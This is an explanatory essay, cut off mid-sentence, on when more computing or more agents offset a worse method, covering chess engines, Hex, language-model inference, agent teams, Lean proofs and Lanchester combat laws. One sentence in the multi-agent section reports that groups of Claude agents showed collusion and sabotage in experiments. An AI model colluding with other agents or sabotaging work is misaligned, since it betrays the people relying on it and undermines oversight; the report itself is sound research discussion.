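An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 200 rating points, E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. With a lead of 400 rating points, the stronger player should score about 91.

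Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, notes two limits of the rating system. Adding the same number to everyone's rating changes no prediction, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful. The system also assumes that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X will beat Z. This is false in rock, paper, scissors, so the ratings are useless for that game.

Draws also complicate rating comparisons. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points.

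### New programs on old computers

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 paper put its speed at about 1.5 trillion instructions a second. In 2003 a program called Deep Junior drew a match with Kasparov while running at about a hundredth of that speed.

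A few games are weak evidence that two players are equally strong. The research group AI Impacts points out that Deep Blue's victory does not imply that it had a higher rating than Kasparov. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, no program passed the highest human rating until 2006.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, made a more controlled comparison by limiting how many positions a newer program, Stockfish 8 from 2016, could search. He simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slower copies of itself and older programs. Stockfish dropped to Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions a second. A desktop processor from 1994 could run 70 million, so with later software a home computer might have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

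Hippke revised the date a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using records of how many positions per second Stockfish searches on old computers rather than instruction counts. He concluded that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer of 1997. Actual programs of the period reached that level on home computers only around 2006, so better software was equivalent to roughly nine years of hardware progress. The date could be off, since Hippke thought his matching of speeds to years might be wrong by a factor of a few. Old computers also had less memory than his tests assumed, but a version of Stockfish rewritten for old processors would probably have done better.

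Newer programs save computing partly by discarding unpromising moves early. A chess position usually has 20 to 40 legal moves. According to the Stockfish developers, version 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 of them per turn when it searches 50 turns deep. That comes to about 640 million positions, compared with about 7 × 10⁷³ for a program that considers 30 moves per turn. Because it discards moves, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a complete search would have found.

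The same approach gives a program a large advantage over people. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would match the human champion if the champion had a thousand times as long to think.

### An old program on a new computer

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, also ran the test in the other direction. He played Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. It was clearly the better program, but the result gave no break-even ratio, because a player that loses every game could be weaker by any amount.

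Hippke therefore reduced the number of positions Stockfish searched per move until the two programs played equally well. At that point Rebel searched 16 million positions per move and Stockfish 20,000, a ratio of 800. On his computer, Rebel took 21 seconds per move and Stockfish took 0.026 seconds.

He later rented a server and played 1,911 games with both programs at full speed. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it 941 points behind, give or take 63. If Stockfish's rating is 3630, Rebel's is 2689. On a 1994 processor Rebel was rated 2415, so about 200 times as much computing added only 274 points, or 36 per doubling.

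The ratio of 800 applies only at Rebel's level of play. Rebel would need another 941 points to equal Stockfish at full speed. At 36 points per doubling, that would take 26 doublings, or about 70 million times as much computing. The true figure is probably higher, because each doubling usually helps less than the one before.

From the same data, Hippke attributed 23% of the progress in chess over about 25 years to computing and 77% to software. Over the eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, he put the split at about half and half. He warned against quoting a single percentage. Each further doubling of computing adds fewer rating points, so computing's share shrinks as the period gets longer. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives computing a larger share, between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and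 oil exploration.

### What a doubling is worth

Hippke measured the falling returns by having Stockfish 8 play copies of itself with half the thinking time. He compared the results with a similar experiment on Houdini 3, a program from 2013. The table gives the Elo points gained from each doubling of search. (Stockfish's actual position counts were about 7% higher than those shown.)

| Positions searched per move | Houdini 3 | Stockfish 8 |
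|---|---|---|
| 64,000 → 128,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 128,000 → 256,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 256,000 → 512,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 512,000 → 1 million | 115 | 108 |
| 1 million → 2 million | 93 | 35 |
| 2 million → 4 million | 79 | 28 |
| 4 million → 8 million | not tested | 20 |
| 8 million → 16 million | not tested | 14 |

Houdini's gains fall steadily. Stockfish's also fall, but unevenly, because Hippke played only 100 to 1,000 games for each step. Increasing Houdini's search from 512,000 positions to eight times as many adds 287 points, so it should score 84% against the original. Increasing Stockfish 8's search from one million positions to 16 million adds only 97 points, for an expected score of 64%. A rival with a better method worth 100 points could therefore match an opponent with 16 times the computing power.

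The last few Stockfish figures may be too low, because Hippke used no prepared openings and strong programs that start from the normal position draw most of their games. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's own measurements, reports a match played from a variety of openings. A copy with eight times as long to think scored 78%, a lead of 218 points or about 73 per doubling, even though the copy with less time was already searching about two million positions per move.

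Agent A is one doubling ahead of agent B after allowing for its waste, so at this rate it would lead by 73 points and should score 60%.

This assumes that A can use all its computing on one problem. When the Stockfish developers gave a copy eight times as long to think, it gained 218 points, but when they gave it eight processors instead, it gained only 179. The eight processors played about as well as one processor running five and a half times as fast, and the rest of their computing went on duplicated or badly coordinated work.

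### Better programs, or programs for bigger machines?

Developers write a program for the computers of their time. A new program might beat an old one on a modern machine because it is better at any speed, or only because its methods suit a lot of computing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the two. He proposed two matches:

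- Run the old program on its original hardware, and find how little computing the new program needs to equal it.
- Run the new program on modern hardware, and find how much computing the old program needs to equal it.

If the new program is better by a constant factor, both matches give the same ratio. If it mainly suits bigger machines, the second ratio is much larger.

Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to reach Stockfish 13's level. When he slowed version 13 down to version 3's level instead, the ratio was about 27, though he played only ten games. The two ratios are much further apart over longer periods. Christiano estimated from Hippke's graphs that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. Rebel, a program from the 1990s, would need tens of millions of times as much computing to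 play like Stockfish 13.

More recent tests show a mixture of both effects. *Useful data* compares Stockfish 14, from 2021, with Stockfish 17, from 2024. In games where each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, version 14 needs about six times as long to match version 17. In games six times as long, it needs about 16 times as long. The second figure is an extrapolation, because version 17 was still ahead when version 14 had eight times as long, the largest handicap in the published data. A factor of six is 2.6 doublings and a factor of 16 is four, so roughly two thirds of the improvement, measured in doublings, is present in very short games. The rest appears only with more computing.

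A newer chess program's lead in Elo points can shrink as games get longer, even while the older program needs more extra computing to catch up. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rated Stockfish versions 8 to 18 on one desktop processor in March. Version 18 was 521 points ahead of version 8 in the shortest games but only 356 points ahead in the longest, which alone could suggest that the newer program is especially good at playing with little computing. In the Stockfish project's data for one set of openings, version 17's lead over version 14 fell from 108 points to 72 as the games got longer, even though version 14 needed more extra time to catch up. Longer games produce more draws, and each doubling of computing adds fewer points, so a smaller lead can take more computing to close. To find out how much computing a better method is worth, researchers should therefore measure how much extra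 computing the older method needs to match it, rather than the difference in Elo points.

The way developers test their programs may explain part of the pattern. As Hippke explained, Stockfish developers test most changes in games lasting about half a minute, because they need thousands of games, but competition games last up to 90 minutes. The developers have little reason to care how well the program would play on a computer from the 1980s.

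Programs that rely on large neural networks seem to depend more on big machines. Leela Chess Zero, one of the best of them, can beat programs like Stockfish 8 on modern hardware. Hippke found that it reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz processor from the 1990s, but Stockfish 8 needed only half as much computing to reach that rating. An old computer might not have enough memory to run Leela with larger networks.

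The best chess programs of 2026 differ modestly in quality. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ran from January to April, Stockfish beat the newcomer Reckless by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. That score corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points, less than the 73 gained from one doubling of thinking time in the Stockfish project's match.

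### Computing spent before the game

These comparisons count only the computing a program uses while it plays. Since 2020 Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, and training that network takes a great deal of computing. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team used hundreds of billions of training positions, all scored by one of Leela's networks. A program that plays well with little search may be using the results of computing its developers did earlier.

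Jones measured how the two kinds of computing trade off in Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose it because the rules are simple and the board can be any size. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with the method behind AlphaZero, in which a program learns by playing against itself. He varied the size of the networks and the length of training, saved 2,800 snapshots, and had them play about 700 million games against one another. The best snapshots played about as well as MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

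Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 points per doubling. Under the Elo formula, a 150-point advantage gives an expected score of 70%. Jones describes this as a player with twice its opponent's compute winning about two thirds of the time.

Jones compares this to a game in which each player draws one random number for every unit of computing, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 20 numbers and the other draws 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Agent A, with twice as many useful draws as B, would win just as often. Jones suggests that Hex programs may in effect be picking from a pool of strategies that grows with their computing, but he accepts that the similarity could be a coincidence.

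Perfect play took about seven times as much training each time the board grew by one row and one column, so a 9 × 9 board required about 118,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Two programs with very different amounts of training could therefore play equally well on a small board but be badly mismatched on a large one.

On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computing per move, until it was hardly searching. Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because he had expected the same improvement to take much less computing during play than in training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

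Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. Training ten times as much adds nine times the original training computation and removes fourteen fifteenths of the computation used in playing. This reduces the total only if the program would otherwise have used at least 9.6 times as much computation on playing as on training. Heavy training is therefore a waste for a program that plays only a few games, but it may be efficient for one that millions of people use.

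### What games leave out

Chess and Hex have no hidden information, unlike poker or most business decisions. They also reward players only for doing better than their opponents. Stockfish's enormous lead over Rebel would matter much less in a task with a fixed standard that both programs could meet.

Chess may also be an unusual case among computing problems. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess has a long record of steady progress, built from many small tricks, and that people study it partly for that reason. On some other problems, a single discovery has cut the computing needed by many orders of magnitude, while on others algorithms have hardly improved since the early days of computers. Sherry and Thompson found a similar spread in their history of 113 problems. The ratios of 6, 32 or 800 from chess are therefore poor guides to other tasks, though the ratio's tendency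 to grow with the standard of play may be more general.

Normal games also start with equal forces, whereas a larger agent outside chess often has more money, equipment or allies. Handicap matches come closer to this. *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, discusses games in which Stockfish 11 started without one of its knights against a full set of pieces. As Kaufman read the results, Stockfish broke even with Arasan 22, which was rated 3141. He found this hard to believe, because Arasan's rating was nearly 300 points above that of Magnus Carlsen, then the human champion. Skill can make up for only so much missing material, however, since a player with only a king cannot force checkmate no matter how many positions it searches.

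## Evidence from language models and teams of agents

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then write it. The same model can answer questions, write software and prove theorems, whereas a chess or Hex program plays only one game. Developers can make an agent larger by using a larger model or, now that language models also work in teams, by running more copies of it. Both approaches test whether extra resources can make up for a worse method in systems that can do many kinds of task.

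### Computing for training and computing for answers

Developers spend computing on a language model in two places. Training happens before release. The model first learns to predict a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Answering, also called inference, happens each time someone uses the model. It takes more computing if the model writes out long reasoning or tries a question several times. A common approximation, which covers only pretraining and answering, is:

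computing for training = 6 · N · D

computing for answers = 2 · N · T

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model learns from, and T is the number of tokens it generates while in use.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used these formulas to compare a small model that took longer over its answers with a model about 14 times its size that answered each question once. The questions were 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Both models learned from the same amount of text, and both had the same total computing for training and answers together. The small model took much less computing to train, so it could spend the difference on its answers. If w is T divided by D, counting one ordinary answer per question, the small model could use this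 many times the computing of an ordinary answer:

14 + 3 × 13 / w

| Tokens written in use, relative to tokens in training (w) | Computing per answer, relative to one ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model used the extra computing to revise its answers, or to search through possible steps with a verifier, a second model that scores them. It generally did better than the larger model on easy and medium questions, and with light use it also did better on some hard ones. Under heavy use, when the computing saved on training is spread over many more answers, the larger model did better on hard questions. On the hardest questions, the extra computing helped very little.

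Difficulty matters so much because trying again helps little when the chance of success on each try is very small. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 16 independent tries 56% of the time, and almost always in 258. If its chance is one in 10,000, it will solve the problem in 258 tries only 2.5% of the time.

The model must also recognise a correct answer when it finds one. If nothing can check the answers, the model can take a majority vote among them. On yes-or-no questions, five independent answers that are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so the extra computing makes the result worse.

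The small model's results also depended on how it used its answering time. Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each level of difficulty and matched the results of 256 independent attempts with about 64, which puts the break-even ratio for the plainer method at four. But they rated the difficulty of each question by sampling 2,048 answers to it, and they did not count that computation in the comparison.

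Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, pointed out that the method that uses the least computing may not be the fastest. They gave similar problems to a newer model. One long chain of reasoning used fewer tokens than a vote among several separate answers, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast because the model wrote those answers in parallel. The vote therefore suits a user who is short of time.

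Users can often set how much effort a current model puts into an answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured the effect of this setting on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At the second-highest of its four effort levels, Neon scored about 60 on the company's general index for less than $3.90 a task. At the highest level it scored 61 for $6.44, so about one extra point cost at least 65% more. On a visual reasoning test called GDP.pdf, the score fell from 33.4% to 28.0% at the highest level. Even at that level, Neon scored below two rival models on the general index.

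### Better methods against more computing

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines progress in AI software as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. The size of this reduction is the break-even ratio between old and new methods.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on one numerical scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a developer using methods from two years ago would need about 36 times (6 × 6) as much computing to match a new model.

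The same calculation converts any lead into years, by dividing the logarithm of the lead by the logarithm of the yearly gain. Agent A's twentyfold lead in computing is worth 1.7 years, and its tenfold waste sets it back 1.3 years, leaving it less than five months ahead of agent B. A keeps this lead if both agents improve their methods at the same rate, but B will overtake it within five months if A stops improving.

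The yearly gain depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of publicly known recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than the largest commercial ones, and they covered only pretraining. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies. These rates give very different values to the same lead:

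| Lead in computing | Worth at 1.9-fold a year | Worth at sixfold a year | Worth at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 20 times | 4.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 36 times | 5.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

Patel and Han's result also makes it harder to separate method from resources. Data is a resource, so a developer who gets better text has partly improved its resources. But if it found the text by inventing a better filter, the gain belongs to its method. Estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually include both kinds of improvement.

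Some new methods also save far more computing in large training runs than in small ones, as the switch from the LSTM to the transformer did. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that much of the apparent progress in methods would have been smaller if developers had not also used more computing each year. Davidson uses invented numbers to show how to check this. In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the gain in efficiency appears to be 3.3-fold. The company could also run the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the gain at the original scale is 2.5-fold. The two calculations resemble the pair of matches that Christiano proposed for chess programs. Davidson guesses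 that the two results differ little when companies repeat the measurement every few months, and he asks companies to publish the figures.

At the end of 2026, people inside the leading companies credited better methods with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated this growth, but that computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Both claims can be true if researchers need computing to find better methods, because they have to train models to test each idea.

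*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a model on that assumption. It measures capability by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that AI agents complete about half the time. Time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, spending on computing also produces better methods, so the two growth rates must be proportional. If computing grew half as fast, time horizons would too. Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental evidence as limited, and their model assumes that better software could not drive progress alone.

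More recent data are hard to explain by steady growth in computing. OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining and before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, which predict this error from the amounts of computing and data, progress should have slowed. The acceleration suggests better methods or data, but nobody outside the company can work out how much each contributed without knowing how much computing each model used.

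Laws that identify powerful models by the computation used to train them must also account for better training methods. When Anthropic supported a California AI law, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, most of the Claude models released that year used less, including some of the most capable. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵, even though it expects this to affect its own models more than most because it believes it trains them more efficiently than its rivals do.

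### Equal scores at different prices

Buyers of AI models can compare efficiency in money. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis tested three models as coding agents, each working through its developer's own software, and found almost equal scores:

| Model | Coding score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

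A budget of $1,000 would cover about 146 tasks with Neon or 65 with Fable. Fable's break-even ratio in money is about 2.3 at this level. These figures are based on prices, which may be higher or lower than a company's computing costs.

Which of two models ranks as more efficient can depend on the resource measured. Neon scored one point higher on the general index than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and used about 15% more tokens per task, so Carbon was more efficient in tokens. But Neon's tokens were 25% cheaper at standard prices and it generated them almost twice as fast, so it cost 17% less and took 40% less time.

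Across the industry, computing capacity has grown and become better used at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Amdahl's law

A developer with plenty of computing can also run many agents at once. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the limit of this approach in 1967. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers and the rest must happen in order, then:

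speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p / n )

If a job takes one worker 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can be split among several workers, then twenty workers need 5 + 95/20 = 9.75 hours, a speed-up of 10.3. A thousand workers need about 5.1 hours, a speed-up of 19.6. No number of workers can finish in less than 5 hours, so the speed-up never exceeds 20.

A better method has no such cap. The next table shows how many workers a team needs, on a job that is 95% parallel, to match one worker whose method is faster:

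| How much faster the single worker's method is | Workers the team needs |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 |
| 5 times | 7 |
| 10 times | 19 |
| 15 times | 57 |
| 19 times | 361 |
| 20 times | No number is enough |

Agent A's extra computing looks like less of an advantage on such a job. Suppose B is a single worker who finishes in an hour, while A has 20 workers of the same speed but uses a method that takes ten times as many steps. One of A's workers would need ten hours alone. All 20 together would need 58.5 minutes, or 30 minutes if the whole job could be split among them.

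The law assumes a job of fixed size, but people with more workers often take on larger jobs, and the part that must be done in order may then be a smaller share of the work. The law also assumes that coordination takes no time. A team of 8 has 28 pairs of members who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for the team size at which the burden of coordination outweighs the benefit of adding agents. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding people to a late software project makes it later. In its tests on building web applications, teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. Larger teams used more tokens per agent, so total token use grew faster than the number of agents.

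### When extra agents help and when they hurt

Researchers can tell whether a team uses computing better than a single agent only if both get the same amount. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same instructions, tools and computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and type of team, using six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents worked separately in the first kind of team, talked to one another in the second, and were directed by a coordinator in the third. In the fourth, they had a coordinator and also talked to one another.

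The best result was an 80.8% improvement over a single agent, by a team with a coordinator on financial analysis. The worst was a 70% decline, by agents working separately on a planning task in a game. If a single agent succeeded 30% of the time, these teams would succeed 54% and 9% of the time. Financial analysis divides easily into parts that agents can research separately. In the planning task, each step depends on the ones before, and every kind of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that talked to one another did 9.2% better than a single agent.

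Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to how a team divides its budget and information. A single agent has everything it has read and done in one record. Team members must summarise their work in messages, which takes tokens and loses detail, and each has fewer tokens left for the task. The teams' losses were larger on tasks that required many different tools.

Teams also amplified errors. By the study's measure, they did so by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse, so a better model can remove the reason for having a team. Above that level there was less left to gain, while coordination took as much effort as before.

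These rules are rough. The statistical model behind them explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases Kim and colleagues held back for testing. The study also compared arrangements only on equal computing budgets, which is narrower than what most buyers need to know. A company that adds agents usually adds computing as well, and a team that loses on an equal budget might win on a larger one.

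*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They had more trouble as equals with their own goals and no hierarchy, and experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

### Proofs by dozens of agents, and by a thousand

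The largest successes for teams of agents in autumn 2026 came from rewriting mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This work suits teams unusually well because agents can split a proof into smaller statements and prove them separately, and the checker rejects a faulty proof before anyone builds on it.

In September Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, a researcher and dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on others and which ones were ready to work on.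 They already had enough computing but needed a better way to organise it.

Anthropic then repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, without the special platform or a researcher's guidance. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and all of them shared notes through a database. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first run, used a third of the output tokens, and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

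Not all of this was due to the larger team. The second team used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first project had already proved. Adding agents does not by itself reduce the total number of tokens, so the fall suggests that the second team had less work to do or a better method. If the first team had 50 agents, the second used more than twice as many agent-hours (28,700 compared with 13,200).

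Hardware also limited the runs. A machine shared by all the agents ran short of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs. It solved the problem by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

The company Axiom Math used dozens of agents to formalize an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original in more than 500 articles, totaling some 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published arguments, as well as many small errors. In November the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized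 in Lean*, a 16-million-line version of a 7,500-page reference work on geometry.

These teams did in weeks what would have taken people many years, so parallel effort clearly can replace a great deal of time. But they had human proofs to follow, and that work is easier to divide than finding a new proof. Line count is also a poor measure of success, as the shorter second proof of Fermat's theorem suggests. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a rushed one would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Axiom presents its second project as a single library of definitions and theorems that others can reuse, which is closer to what a good method should achieve.

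### An experiment that would separate size from method

Kim and colleagues kept the amount of computing constant and changed how the agents worked together. Anthropic's two Fermat proofs differed in the number of agents, the model and the starting material. Neither comparison shows how many extra agents make up for a worse method.

A laboratory could give the same unproved statements and lemmas to teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents running one model, and record the time and total tokens each team needs. It could then repeat the test with an older model, or a worse system for sharing work, to find how many more agents the weaker set-up needs to finish as quickly. Repeating this at several levels of difficulty would show whether that number stays roughly constant, grows as it does in chess, or becomes infinite because the weaker set-up never finishes. The tests should also include long planning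 tasks and questions that no program can check. Teams perform best with a proof checker, so results from Lean alone would overstate what a large number of agents can do elsewhere.

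## When a larger player beats a smaller one in a direct contest

In a direct contest, each player can destroy the other's resources or exploit its habits. This differs from work on a mathematical proof, where the agents have no opponent, and from gradual competition between rivals that grow side by side. Being larger helps a great deal in some direct contests and not at all in others.

### Lanchester's square law

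The best-known theory of force comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who proposed in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) that a fighting force's strength is the average effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the law in a few lines. Suppose R red units fight G green ones. Each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red units an hour:

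dR/dt = −g · G

dG/dt = −r · R

Here dR/dt is the rate at which the number of red units changes. It follows that rR² and gG² both fall at the same rate, 2rgRG, so the difference between them never changes:

rR² − gG² = constant

If the difference is positive at the start, red cannot reach zero first, so red wins. A larger force benefits twice from its numbers, because it does more damage and spreads the damage it takes over more units.

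A force with three times as many units can therefore offset a disadvantage of up to nine times in the effectiveness of each unit. If 3,000 units fight 1,000 that are each nine times as effective, the two forces are equally strong and destroy each other. If the smaller force's units are only eight times as effective, the larger force wins with 1,000 units left.

Agent A is a tenth as efficient as agent B, so it needed ten times B's resources to match it when results were proportional to computing. Under the square law, A needs only √10, or about 3.2, times B's resources. Suppose A has 1,000 drones and B has 50 that are each ten times as effective. A's strength is 0.1 × 1,000² = 100,000, and B's is 1 × 50² = 2,500. A destroys all of B's drones and loses about 13 of its own.

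### When the larger side cannot use its numbers

The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit throughout the battle, that a unit picks a new target as soon as it destroys the last one, and that neither side gets reinforcements. If any of these assumptions fails, having more units may help much less.

A smaller force can try to fight the larger one in parts. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units and green's are three times as effective, so red is stronger by 4 to 3 and wins. If green can fight the reds one half at a time, green wins with 58% of its units left. Splitting a force into N equal groups that fight one after another divides its strength by N. B would have to split A's drones into more than 40 groups to win.

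Each side may instead fire at random into an area where it knows the enemy to be, so its shots hit more often when more enemies are there. Each side's losses then depend on both sides' numbers, and the constant becomes rR − gG. This is Lanchester's linear law, under which three times the numbers offset only three times the quality. It also describes hand-to-hand fighting in which only a fixed number of people can reach each other. Under this law, A would still beat B, but it would lose 500 drones instead of 13.

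MacKay also considers a small, highly effective force facing a crowd. The small force always has targets, while most of the crowd has nobody to shoot at. Suppose 1,000 red units face 50 green ones that are each 100 times as effective. Under the square law, red has four times green's strength. But if only one red unit at a time can engage each green unit, red will be down to 82 units when green is down to 25. From there, green would win even if the rest of the battle followed the square law.

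A side can also use some of its units to make the others more effective. If each fighting unit's effectiveness is proportional to the number of support units, their combined effectiveness is greatest when half of all units are in support. Even where strength grows with the square of the number of fighting units, a side does better to keep some units in support.

### Evidence from battles

The square law's best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a recent analysis in which the law accounts for 99% of the variation in troop numbers. But the linear law accounts for 90% and a logarithmic law for 94%, so a single battle does not distinguish the laws very well. At Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, none of the basic laws fits the daily casualties.

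Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, analysed 60 short engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44 and compared them with an earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905. The ratio of the two forces did not predict the winner well in either set.

The losses were even harder to explain. Under the square law, doubling one side's relative numbers should at first double the enemy's relative losses, while under the linear law it should make no difference. But in both sets of battles, the larger side tended to have relatively higher losses. In the Italian engagements, the enemy's relative losses were about a third lower when a side's relative numbers doubled, though the correlation was weak.

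Extra troops probably did not cause these losses. Commanders may gather more troops where they expect a hard fight, and Fain found that defenders in fortified positions inflicted casualties at almost three times the attackers' rate. When Fain replaced head counts with a measure of combat power that included weapons, terrain, weather and sometimes morale and leadership, the stronger side did tend to suffer relatively lower losses. But this measure combines numbers and quality, which the square law treats separately.

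Another explanation is that many troops never fight. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, found that in American Civil War battles the ratio of the two sides' losses was the inverse of the ratio of troops effectively engaged. A side with twice as many troops in action suffered about half the enemy's losses, as the square law predicts for the start of a battle. An army's total size mattered less than its ability to get its units into action.

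Lanchester's square law does not hold even in the air, the setting he had in mind. Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns in *Air Power Review* and found no square law. They did find a difference between attack and defence, and they believe the usual advice to concentrate on the offensive obscures it.

MacKay describes a general version of the law in which the exponent on numbers can take any value. The best-fitting exponents vary enormously between battles, and MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting any particular one. An analysis of a range of battles by D. S. Hartley implies an exponent of about 0.7. The exponent makes a large difference:

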